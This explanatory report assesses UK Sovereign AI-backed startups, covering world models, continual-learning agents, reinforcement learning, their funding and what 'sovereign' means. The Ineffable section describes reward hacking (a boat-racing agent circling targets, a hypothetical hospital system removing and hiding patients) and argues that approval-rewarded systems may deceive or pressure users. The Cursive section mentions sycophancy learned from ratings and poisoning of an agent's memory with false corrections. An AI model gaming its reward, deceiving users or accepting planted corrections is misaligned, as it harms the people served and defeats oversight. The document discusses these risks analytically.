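An air-gapped customer would buy the chips, but the rental price is a rough guide to the cost of owning and running them. Sixteen chips would cost about $4,200 a year for each of 100 programmers, which a defence company could justify if the agent saved each a few days' work. For a team of ten, the cost would be $42,000 each, and the smaller model or a shared private cloud would make more sense. Cosine also sells access through its own cloud and through separate systems for single customers.

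### What has come of Cosine's computing time

Cosine planned to use about a third of its 500,000 hours for software engineering and the rest for other work in regulated industries, such as testing computer security, investigating money laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials. At the fund's valuation, the award is worth about £2.3 million. Li said it would let Cosine train its model on "sovereign infrastructure" for the first time.

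Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, lists BT, HSBC and BAE Systems among the organisations that signed memoranda of understanding in June to help shape Cosine's model. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reports that Vodafone Business joined the project in July. Such memoranda usually carry no obligation to buy, so they show interest more than demand. Startups Magazine adds that Cosine is "already engaged" with defence contractors, including organisations involved in Britain's nuclear deterrent, but "engaged" could mean anything from early talks to a paid contract.

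The model is running slightly late. In June, Cosine aimed to have it ready for customers by the end of 2026. In July, Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) was still asking the public what the model should be able to do. Cosine later planned to give coalition members early access in the last quarter of 2026 and start commercial sales in the first quarter of 2027. A delay of a few months is common in this kind of work. The first useful evidence will be a comparison between Lumen Sovereign and its base model, ideally run by a coalition member on its own code.

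### How a world model works

Odyssey's models predict video. At each step the model receives the frames so far and the user's latest action, such as a key press or a typed instruction, and generates the next frame. It then adds that frame to its input and repeats the process, much as a language model writes one token at a time. In *Introducing Odyssey-1*, Odyssey's chief executive calls this type of model an "action-conditioned dynamics model" (Cameron, 2025).

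Ordinary video generators typically produce all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning. This helps keep the clip consistent, but a viewer can't change what happens halfway through. A world model, by contrast, can generate the street on the left if a user turns left after three seconds.

To predict well, the model has to learn regularities in how things behave. If a video shows a glass sliding towards the edge of a table, a model trained on many videos of falling objects will probably show the glass falling, though nobody has given it an equation for gravity. The patterns it learns are statistical, so it may also show something impossible, especially in a situation that was rare in its training videos.

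### Why small errors build up

A world model's mistakes become part of its input. If a glass is slightly the wrong shape in one frame, the model uses that shape to predict the next one. After enough mistakes, the frames look unlike anything in the training data, and the predictions get even worse.

At 20 frames a second, a minute of video takes 1,200 predictions. If each prediction increased the existing error by 0.1%, the error would be about 3.3 times as large after a minute. At 1%, it would be about 150,000 times as large, and the picture would have stopped making sense long before then. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but the example shows why a modest improvement in each frame can keep a video coherent for much longer.

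Cameron told The Decoder in 2025 that a general model would stay stable for only 20 to 30 seconds. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Odyssey demos interactive AI-generated video*, Odyssey made its first public model more stable by training it further on video from a small number of places. The model then stayed consistent for about two and a half minutes, although Odyssey claimed five minutes or more in its own announcement. This training limited the model to showing places like those in the video.

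Odyssey later found a more general method. *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) describes three stages of training. The model first learns from a large collection of ordinary video, then learns to respond to actions, and finally trains on long sequences so that small errors don't accumulate and make it unstable.

Adding sound makes the problem harder. Starchild-1 was Odyssey's first model to generate both sound and pictures, and Cameron (2026) notes in *Introducing Starchild-1* that errors in one can quickly destabilise the other. If a door slams in the sound but stays open in the picture, the model has to continue from an inconsistent scene.

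### The time limit for each frame

Interactive video also has to be fast. At 20 frames a second, the model has 50 milliseconds to produce each frame, and sending the user's action and the finished frame over the network adds further delay. Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-2*, says that most video generators took one to two minutes to make five seconds of video. At 20 frames a second, that is 0.6 to 1.2 seconds per frame, or 12 to 24 times the 50-millisecond limit.

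Odyssey's models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it in each pass until an image appears. To save time, Odyssey trains a version of the model that gets a similar result in only a few passes. The model also caches intermediate results from earlier frames, as language models do for earlier tokens.

The time limit restricts how large the model can be. A larger model usually predicts better but takes longer to generate each frame, and a late frame is useless to someone steering. Running the model this fast was also expensive at first. In May 2025 Odyssey said its infrastructure cost $1 to $2 per user per hour.

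### Odyssey's models and their rivals

Odyssey released four interactive video models between May 2025 and April 2026. The figures for Odyssey-2 Pro come from Cameron's *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (2026), and the rest come from the sources above.

| Model | Released | Speed | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey-1 | May 2025 | Up to 30 frames a second | 2.5 minutes (The Decoder) or at least 5 (Odyssey) |
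| Odyssey-2 | October 2025 | 20 frames a second | Several minutes |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | January 2026 | 22 frames a second | Minutes |
| Odyssey-2 Max | April 2026 | Real time | At least 2 minutes |

The durations barely changed over the year, but the models became much more general and, on Odyssey's measurements, better at physics. Odyssey-2 Max is about three times the size of Odyssey-2 Pro and was trained with ten times as much computing power. Its score on the physics part of VBench 2, a public test of generated video, rose from 49.67 to 58.52. The best of Nvidia's Cosmos models in the comparison scored 44.92.

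Odyssey's claim to the highest physics score of any world model it evaluated holds on VBench 2 but not on the physics part of a second test, PAI-Bench, where Odyssey-2 Max scored 93.02 and the same Nvidia model scored 93.50. Odyssey also excluded ordinary video generators from the comparison because they are not interactive. Its lead in duration was clearer, since the Nvidia model generated only 30 seconds of video.

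Two more models followed in May 2026. Starchild-1 added sound, a month after the government had said that Odyssey's models learn "through sights, sounds, words". *Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) introduced a model that lets several people share one simulated world, using the 1990s video game GoldenEye. According to The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation*, one part of the system tracks the game for up to four players, and another draws each player's view. This division matters because the players' views need to agree on where everyone is, which is hard if a model generates each person's video separately.

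Odyssey has strong competition. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a model that generates interactive video on a single H100. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* reports that Runway, an American company known for video generation, has a family of world models, including one for making robot training data. The most direct challenge may come from Nvidia, which released Cosmos 3 in June 2026. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, including 400 million videos and records of how people and robots move. *Cosmos 3* (2026) adds that a further-trained version ranked first on RoboArena, a comparison of programs that control robots.

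Nvidia makes Cosmos 3 openly available, so Odyssey has to offer something good enough that customers will pay for it. Some of Odyssey's investors also compete with it. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reported that Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD took part in Odyssey's June funding round. Three months later AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion.

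### Robots, cars and defence

Sovereign AI expects Odyssey's work to have applications in robotics, defence and simulation. Odyssey has made the most progress towards robotics. In October 2026 it launched Odyssey-3, which provides a general model of the world that developers can combine with a policy, a program that chooses a machine's next action. The policy is meant to need fewer examples because the world model can already predict, for instance, that a cup will move when a hand pushes it.

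*Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) describes demonstrations of the model. Robot arms completed tasks after tens of hours of human demonstrations and recovered from errors, such as a missed grasp, that the human demonstrations did not include. A driving policy trained on about 20 hours of data drove a car on real roads in India. The model also guided drones indoors, and the robotics company Flexion used it to control humanoid robots.

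These results are promising, particularly given the small amount of driving data. But Odyssey chose what to show, and a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. For the car, the most useful figures would be the distance it covered and how often a person had to take over. 송 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*, that more than ten companies working on robots and other machines now license Odyssey-3. That is better evidence that the model is useful, though some of those companies may only be trying it out.

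Odyssey also reports a score of 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test in which models continue videos of real physics experiments, and says this is the highest on the leaderboard. The score uses the best of eight attempts at each task. Under that rule, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five would pass 83% of tasks on a pass-or-fail test. An average score would be more informative because a robot usually gets only one attempt at a task such as carrying a glass.

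The defence uses are still mostly prospective. Odyssey offered Odyssey-2 Max to selected partners in defence and other fields, and named defence as a future market for Starchild-1 and Agora-1. Agora-1 is a plausible step towards simulators for training soldiers, who often practise in groups, but it simulates a 1990s video game and is far from something an army could trust. Soldiers who practise with slightly wrong physics may learn the wrong lessons, and engineers can inspect and correct the rules in conventional simulators.

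### What Odyssey's computing time was for

Neither the fund nor the government said what Odyssey would train with its supercomputer time or how many hours it received. The average award was about 500,000 hours.

Odyssey-2 Max came out five days after the fund announced the award, and Odyssey trained it on several hundred Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer than those in Isambard-AI, so the award probably contributed little or nothing to that model. It could have helped with Odyssey-3, but there is no public evidence either way.

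Odyssey also had plenty of its own computing power. If "several hundred" means 400 chips, and each does about twice the work of a processor in Isambard-AI, Odyssey's cluster could match an award of 500,000 hours in about 26 days. In June the company raised $310 million, about a hundred times the value of an average award, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. A shortage of computing power probably would not have held Odyssey back for long, though the free hours may have been useful before that money arrived, or for experiments that its British researchers would otherwise have had to postpone.

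## Cursive and Ineffable Intelligence: systems that learn from experience

Most AI models do nearly all their learning before release, from text, images and other data that people made. Cursive and Ineffable Intelligence, both based in London, want to build systems that keep learning from the results of their actions. Cursive is working on agents that improve while customers use them. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers things by trial and error, without any human data. Neither company seems to have published results from such a system yet, so the case for each rests on its founders' earlier work and the general idea of learning from experience.

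### Why a released model stops learning

A model's parameters normally stay the same after its developer releases it. The model can still use new information in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it loses that information when the conversation ends. Suppose an agent handles insurance claims, and on Monday a clerk tells it that one hospital writes the month before the day. The agent reads that hospital's dates correctly for the rest of Monday, but on Tuesday it starts a new conversation and misreads them again.

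The developer can make the lesson last by training the model further, so that the correction changes its parameters, or by saving the correction in a separate memory for the agent to consult. A saved note is easy to read and delete. A change to the parameters is harder to inspect but can help in cases no note covers, such as a second hospital with the same habit. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) argues for an approach built around memory, and Cursive seems to be taking a similar one.

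### Forgetting, misleading feedback and out-of-date tests

Training a model on new material tends to damage what it learned before, because the same parameters serve many skills. If the claims agent spends three months learning about hospital bills, the changes that help with bills may make it worse at car accident claims. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers often mix old examples into the new training to reduce it, but they then have to store those examples and pay to train on them again.

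Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random values, so that some are always available for new learning.

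Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, says in a talk abstract on ICARL's *Invited Speakers* page that the method greatly improves continual learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he thinks the ideas behind the method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That claim goes beyond the image experiment, which measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

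An agent also needs feedback on how well it did, and customers rarely give it clearly. A clerk who accepts an agent's decision may have checked it or may have been in a hurry. Praise can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. An agent that learned from such ratings every day could gradually start flattering users too, and its developer would have no single update to withdraw.

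Some people will mislead an agent on purpose. A fraudster could feed the claims agent false corrections until it accepted a certain kind of forged invoice. Researchers already study this problem, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey of attacks on agents' long-term memory and defences against them.

Continual learning also makes safety tests go out of date. Customers usually assume a model will behave as it did in testing. If an agent changes every day and a thorough test takes two weeks, the newest thoroughly tested version is always about 14 updates old. If 100 customers each have an agent that learns from their own work, there are soon 100 different agents to test. A supplier can update less often, keep old versions to go back to, and run a short automatic test after each change. A short test will still miss some problems, and banks and hospitals,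 which have to satisfy regulators, may prefer an agent that doesn't change.

### What Cursive has disclosed

NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* gives the clearest technical description of Cursive's work. Cursive is using the fund's resources to develop "memory-augmented architectures with dramatically larger context windows", with the aim of building a system that can work on its own for long periods and learn continuously from real-world data.

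A larger context window lets an agent process more of its history at once, but it uses a lot of memory. In the 70-billion-parameter model used as an example for Callosum and Doubleword, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 16 GB. A million tokens, which a busy agent could fill in a day or two, would take about 160 GB, more than twice the size of the model. Models also use long inputs unevenly. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage came near the beginning or the end.

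Memory-augmented models are meant to avoid storing everything in full. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), a review of the field, describes designs that compress older material and others that learn which cached results are worth keeping. One method that learns what to keep cut the memory needed for training by 55%. Deciding what to discard is hard because no one yet knows what the agent will need. The clerk's remark about dates is one line in a month of claims, and a system that summarises the month could easily lose it.

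If Cursive relies on memory and doesn't change the parameters, it will avoid much of the forgetting that retraining causes. Its agents would still be vulnerable to bad feedback, because a false correction does harm whether the agent stores it in memory or in its parameters. Their behaviour would also change as the memory filled, so customers would still have to repeat their safety tests.

The government also says that Cursive is building foundation models for "behavioural prediction". This may mean predicting what a user will do next, which would partly solve the shortage of feedback. If the agent predicts that a clerk will approve a claim and the clerk rejects it, the agent can learn from the error without asking anyone, though it would also learn the clerk's bad habits.

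*AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes Cursive's founders as senior DeepMind alumni but names only Talfan Evans, the chief executive. Evans was previously a senior research scientist at DeepMind and a research fellow at Imperial College London, according to Stealth Startup Spy, a newsletter about new companies.

At DeepMind, Evans worked on choosing training data. For *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024), he and three colleagues selected images and captions that their model had not yet learned but that an already trained model handled well. They matched the best existing results with up to 13 times fewer training steps and 10 times less computation. The work is relevant to Cursive because an agent in daily use produces more experience than it can practically learn from, and much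 of it is repetitive or wrong. But the researchers selected from existing datasets and did not study agents that learn while in use.

Cursive does not seem to have made any papers or test results public, and descriptions of its product vary. Stealth Startup Spy puts the team at 15 people and describes models for software that is "dynamic, interactive, and contextual". At the launch, Evans spoke of "a new infrastructure stack for generative AI". Both descriptions sound more like tools for building applications than agents that learn from their work. The tools and agents could fit together if the agents learn inside software that adapts to each user, but a team of 15 cannot pursue many projects at once.

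Cursive's need for computing power is easier to believe than Twig's. Training models on long inputs takes a lot of computation, and NVIDIA reports that Cursive has adopted Megatron-LM, a program for spreading training across many chips. The government said in April that only a handful of laboratories worldwide were pursuing this kind of research, but more companies are entering the field. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* announces that the company has raised $110 million, and offers customers AI that learns from "every task, failure and correction".

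### How reinforcement learning works

Ineffable's method is reinforcement learning. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) compares this method to conditioning in psychology, in which rewards make an animal more likely to repeat an action. The system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the new situation. It then adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and tries again.

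A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The system therefore tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward on the third step counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its full value.

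Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction. If it turns left, it earns 5 points at once for tidying a shelf. If it turns right, it earns nothing for two steps and then 10 points for finding a parcel.

| Choice | Rewards | Return if γ is 0.9 | Return if γ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | 2.5 |

The better choice depends on the discount factor. A designer who sets it too low gets a robot that tidies shelves and ignores parcels.

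The robot can learn these returns by keeping an estimate for each choice, starting at zero, and moving that estimate halfway towards the actual return after each attempt. If γ is 0.9 and the robot goes left first, its estimate for left rises to 2.5 while its estimate for right stays at zero. If it always made the choice with the higher estimate, it would then keep going left and never find the parcel.

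The robot therefore has to explore, perhaps by choosing at random one time in ten. Its first trip to the right raises its estimate for going right to 4.05, and its second raises it to about 6.1. That is more than it can ever get by going left, so the robot now mostly goes right. Practical systems encounter too many situations to keep a separate estimate for each, so they use a neural network that generalises from one situation to similar ones.

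This kind of training needs a different computing setup. As NVIDIA explains, ordinary training sends a fixed dataset through the chips, while a reinforcement learning system produces its data as it goes. It has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop, so a delay at any stage can hold up the rest.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

David Silver, Ineffable's founder, is a professor at University College London and used to lead reinforcement learning at DeepMind. His team's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 after learning first from human games and then from playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

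AlphaZero began by playing against itself almost at random. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The only reward came at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The training program then adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves the search had ranked highest, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero also always had an opponent of suitable strength, because it played against itself.

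Silver and colleagues published the results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million chess games against itself in about nine hours, on about 5,000 of Google's chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

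Training without human games may even have helped. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues compared a self-taught network with one trained on professional players' moves. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at winning.

Games suit this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, every game ends with a clear result, and losing a million games does no harm. Ineffable has to find out how far the method works where some of these conditions are missing.

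### The argument for an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton made the general case for learning from experience in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that developers have already used most of the best human writing, and that in mathematics, programming and science the gains from imitating people are approaching a limit. Models have continued to improve since then, but much of the improvement has come from adding reinforcement learning to models trained on human data. This supports their view that experience is important, but it doesn't show that models can do without human data.

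Their next premise, that imitation cannot produce knowledge people do not have, is too strong if taken literally, because a new combination of known ideas can be a discovery. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose programs, found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. But AlphaEvolve also tested each program automatically and built on the ones that worked, so it learned from trial and error as well as from people.

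Silver and Sutton then argue that experience doesn't run out. A system that acts creates its own data, and as it gets better it can attempt harder problems and create more useful data. Their example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

The essay also argues that rewards should come from the consequences of an action instead of a person's opinion of it beforehand. A judge who rates plans before anyone tries them will mark down a good plan they don't understand. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be excellent. Outside games, the essay suggests using measurements as rewards, such as exam results for a language tutor's pupil, or heart rate and sleep for a fitness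 coach's client.

If these premises hold, systems that learn over months or years should overtake systems trained mainly on human data. The Decoder reports the essay's prediction that experience will become the main way AI improves. The Decoder also describes world models as central to the plan, because a system that can predict the results of its actions needs fewer real attempts.

Ineffable's plan goes further than the essay. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes "a clean base: no pre-training, no human data". In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable says it expects the superlearner to rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. AlphaZero is a precedent for learning without human data, but only in board games, and AlphaProof is not one because it began with human proofs.

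Starting from nothing is much harder in most other settings. Two chess programs that move at random will sometimes reach checkmate, so they have wins to learn from. A system that presses random keys on a 30-key keyboard has about a 1 in 590 trillion chance of typing a particular ten-character command. At a million attempts a second, it would need almost 19 years to try every combination.

DeepMind faced a version of this problem in the strategy game StarCraft II, where random play rarely leads to a sensible strategy. Its AlphaStar system therefore learned from human games before it turned to reinforcement learning. Ineffable could instead start its system on very easy tasks and slowly make them harder. But people would have to design those tasks, which would bring some human knowledge into the system.

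### Vague goals, slow trials and the wrong rewards

A chess game has a definite result, but there is no agreed way to score how good a school policy is or how interesting a theory is. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users state a goal in words, which a second network would turn into measurements. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and change the mix if the user complains of exhaustion.

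This is a reasonable answer for goals that a user can judge within a few weeks, but it is less convincing for a scientific theory whose value may take decades to show. It also brings back some of the human judgement that the essay's approach was meant to avoid. Ineffable can postpone the problem by starting with tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Ineffable Intelligence*, by Lightspeed, one of the company's lead investors, mentions "engineering environments" and unproved theorems, which suggests that the company will start with such tasks.

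Trials in the real world are also slow. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years, and splitting them among a thousand machines would still have taken about five years. Silver and Sutton accept this limit and write that it may naturally restrict how fast AI can improve itself.

Simulation is the usual way round the limit, and NVIDIA expects its work with Ineffable to support models that learn "through simulation and experience". According to Sequoia Capital, however, Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its picture of the world. If they are right, Ineffable will progress fastest in subjects that a computer can represent exactly, such as mathematics. Success there would be weak evidence that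 it could succeed in medicine, one of the fields in which the UK government hopes for breakthroughs.

The most serious objection concerns safety, because a system that maximises a reward may earn it in a way nobody intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle through the same few targets, and scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race. Similarly, a system rewarded for shortening hospital waiting lists might remove patients from the list without treating them.

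Silver and Sutton reply that the reward doesn't have to stay fixed. People who see the boat going round in circles can change what earns points, and a system that learns from its surroundings could detect that people are worried and adjust its behaviour. This works if the harm is visible and builds up slowly.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a system rewarded for users' approval has an incentive to get it by deceiving or pressuring them. The hospital's system, which learned to remove patients, could just as easily learn to hide that they are missing. The essay he criticizes acknowledges that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

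Leaving out human data could make this worse. Language models pick up many human conventions from their training text, and people can often follow their written reasoning. A superlearner that started from nothing might have neither advantage. The fund and the government did not discuss these risks in their April announcements, a notable omission given that the company says it is trying to build superintelligence.

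### The $1.1 billion seed round

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, the largest seed round in European history. Seed rounds usually raise a few million dollars, enough to hire a small team and build a first product. Ineffable's investors were paying for Silver's record and a lot of computing power. At $3 per GPU hour, $1.1 billion would rent the equivalent of all of Isambard-AI for more than seven years, although the company also has to pay its staff.

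Sequoia and Lightspeed, both American venture firms, led the round. The British Business Bank lists the other investors as itself, NVIDIA, Google, Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND. Flying Fish was the first to invest, according to Kahn. Heather Gorham, then a partner there, had approached Silver in early 2024, about two years before he left DeepMind.

Kahn puts Ineffable's valuation at $5 billion, while Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the deal, puts it at $5.1 billion. If the higher figure includes the new money, the investors together bought about 22% of the company.

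The British Business Bank invested $20 million, about 1.8% of the round. The fund's contribution is undisclosed, as Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* also reported. The table shows the stake that different sums would have bought. It uses the exchange rate implied by *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026), which puts the round at £860 million, and assumes that the $5.1 billion valuation includes the new money.

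| Investment | Amount in dollars | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | $20 million | 1.8% | 0.39% |
| The fund, if it paid £1 million | $1.3 million | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| The fund, if it paid £10 million | $12.8 million | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| The fund, if it paid £20 million | $25.6 million | 2.3% | 0.50% |

An investment of £10 million, the top of the fund's usual range, would be about 1.2% of the round. Even if the fund had invested £20 million, the highest limit any source gives, the two public bodies would together own less than 1% of Ineffable. The bank describes the fund's money as "additional capital", so it may have come on top of the $1.1 billion, but that would barely change the percentages.

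If Ineffable were one day worth $100 billion, even a 0.25% stake would be worth $250 million, about 20 times what the fund would have paid for it, though later funding rounds would probably dilute the stake before then. A large return would not show whether so small a share of the round had made any difference to Ineffable.

### Ineffable since April

Ineffable was about five months old when the fund's investment became public. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026. At the end of that month, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) broke the news of his departure. Rose stepped down as a director in July. Ineffable describes him as a friend of Silver's who helped get the company running, not as a co-founder.

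Soon after the funding announcement, NVIDIA and Ineffable said their engineers would work together on computing systems for reinforcement learning. They are starting with NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips and will then try the newer Vera Rubin. On 16 June Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its preferred supplier, and it plans to use one of Google's largest clusters of Vera Rubin chips. Google and NVIDIA both invest in Ineffable and supply it, so some of their investment is likely to come back to them as sales.

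The supercomputer time that Sovereign AI offers Ineffable is small compared with the Google deal. At $3 per GPU hour, the fund's maximum award of 1 million GPU hours is worth about $3 million, or 0.27% of the seed round.

In September Ineffable gave six senior recruits the title of co-founder. Four of them had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh will lead reinforcement learning, Wojciech Czarnecki the science team, Lasse Espeholt computing and engineering strategy, and Chris Apps "mission acceleration". Oh, Czarnecki and Apps all worked on AlphaStar, where they saw how useful human games can be at the start of training. Alexandre Laterre, former head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, will oversee research engineering, and Gorham has joined from Flying Fish to work on computing, fundraising and operations.

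In 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's appointment as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research.

The announcements describe progress in hiring and computing, but no trained system or scientific result. Stanciuc described Ineffable in June as having "grand ambitions and no product", which is normal for a research company less than a year old. A good early test would be whether a system that starts without human proofs can learn to prove theorems as well as one that starts with them.

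## What makes a backed company "sovereign"

Sovereignty normally belongs to states. Applied to a startup, "sovereign" can mean that British people or institutions own the company, that its staff work in Britain, that its systems run under British control, or that other countries need what it makes, which gives Britain leverage. A company can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. DeepMind, for example, does much of its research in London, but Google owns it.

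### Official definitions

In December 2025 the House of Commons science committee asked for a definition of sovereign AI capability. Kendall (2025) replied in a letter that it meant having what Britain needs "to become a global leader in AI". That describes commercial success more than sovereignty, since a country can lead in AI through foreign-owned companies. The committee had also asked how to measure the capability, but Kendall listed only programmes and budgets.

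Ministers later talked more about power. In April 2026 Kendall told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that AI sovereignty was about "reducing over-dependencies" and gaining control and leverage, Computer Weekly reported. In June Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, told the House of Lords that Britain needed "capability, access and influence", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates.

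These statements are not all consistent. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a US government guide for exporters, describes the British position as "about leverage, not control". But *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* called for "greater sovereign control" over AI. Britain could have a lot of one without much of the other, because control means deciding what a system does and who may use it, while leverage means having something that others want badly enough to bargain for.

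The House of Lords Library (2026) found little agreement among experts on what digital sovereignty looks like, but a common theme was a state's capacity to govern its digital economy "on its own terms". A practical test is what Britain could still do if a foreign company or government withdrew a product tomorrow.

The table applies the four meanings to four of the companies and to the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

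| Case | British ownership | Work in Britain | British control of running systems | Leverage for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey | Unclear; investors include Amazon | Partly; also has a team in California | Unclear | Small; has customers but strong rivals |
| Prima Mente | Unclear | Partly; also has an office in San Francisco | Mixed; uses public and rented computers | None yet |
| Cosine | Unclear | Yes, in London | Strong on customers' own machines | Small |
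| Ineffable | Unclear; American firms led its funding round | Yes, in London | Weak; plans to rely on Google Cloud | None yet; no product |
| Isambard-AI | Public money paid for it; Nvidia designed the chips | Yes, in Bristol | Strong day to day | None; Britain needs Nvidia |

### Who owns the company

Owners appoint the directors, decide whether to sell and receive the profits. The nationality of a company's lead investors is a poor guide to who owns it. Sequoia and Lightspeed, both American, led Ineffable's $1.1 billion round, but all the investors in that round together probably hold about 22% of the company. Founders, staff and any earlier backers would own the rest. The lead investors may still have more power than their shares alone would give them, because venture investors often negotiate board seats and a veto over a sale.

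The country where a parent company is registered can also be misleading. Suppose two British founders run a startup called Harrow from Leeds. To please American investors, they set up a Delaware holding company that owns all of Harrow, and they keep 80% of the holding company. Harrow now has an American parent, but its British founders still own most of it and make its decisions.

An American parent can still make a practical difference because it brings American law with it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require US-based companies to hand over data they host, including data held abroad. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. This risk would matter a great deal for a company that stores patients' DNA data, but hardly at all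 for one whose customers keep all their data on their own machines. Narayan (2026) responded to such worries in a letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, saying that the government had assessed the CLOUD Act before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States.

### Where people work

Location largely decides who gets the jobs, where staff pay tax and whose laws govern the work. Sovereign AI asks applicants for computing time to show "substantive" AI research and development in the UK. For its grants, it requires the lead applicant to be a UK-registered organisation but lets foreign partners join. Registration is the weaker test, since anyone can register a British company without employing people in Britain.

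Odyssey and Prima Mente both divide their work between Britain and California, but Prima Mente would find it harder to leave Britain. Its SANDBOX study recruits patients through British memory clinics, and its co-founder Ravi Solanki told Computer Weekly about "deep research collaborations" with Oxford, Imperial and Edinburgh. Odyssey mainly needs engineers, chips and video, all of which it can get in California. To judge how closely a company is tied to Britain, it would be more useful to know how many researchers it has in each country and where its senior managers make decisions than where it has offices.

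Working in two countries also gives both governments some control over the result. American export law generally covers technology developed in the United States, whoever employs the developers. If a Californian team built a model that the US government considered dangerous, the company might need an American licence to use it in London.

### Who controls the running system

Cosine does best on control, because customers that run its agent on an air-gapped network hold their own copy of the model, which nobody outside can switch off. Chief executive Alistair Pullen presented the company's planned Lumen Sovereign model as an answer to the risk of depending on a few foreign suppliers, according to IT Brief UK.

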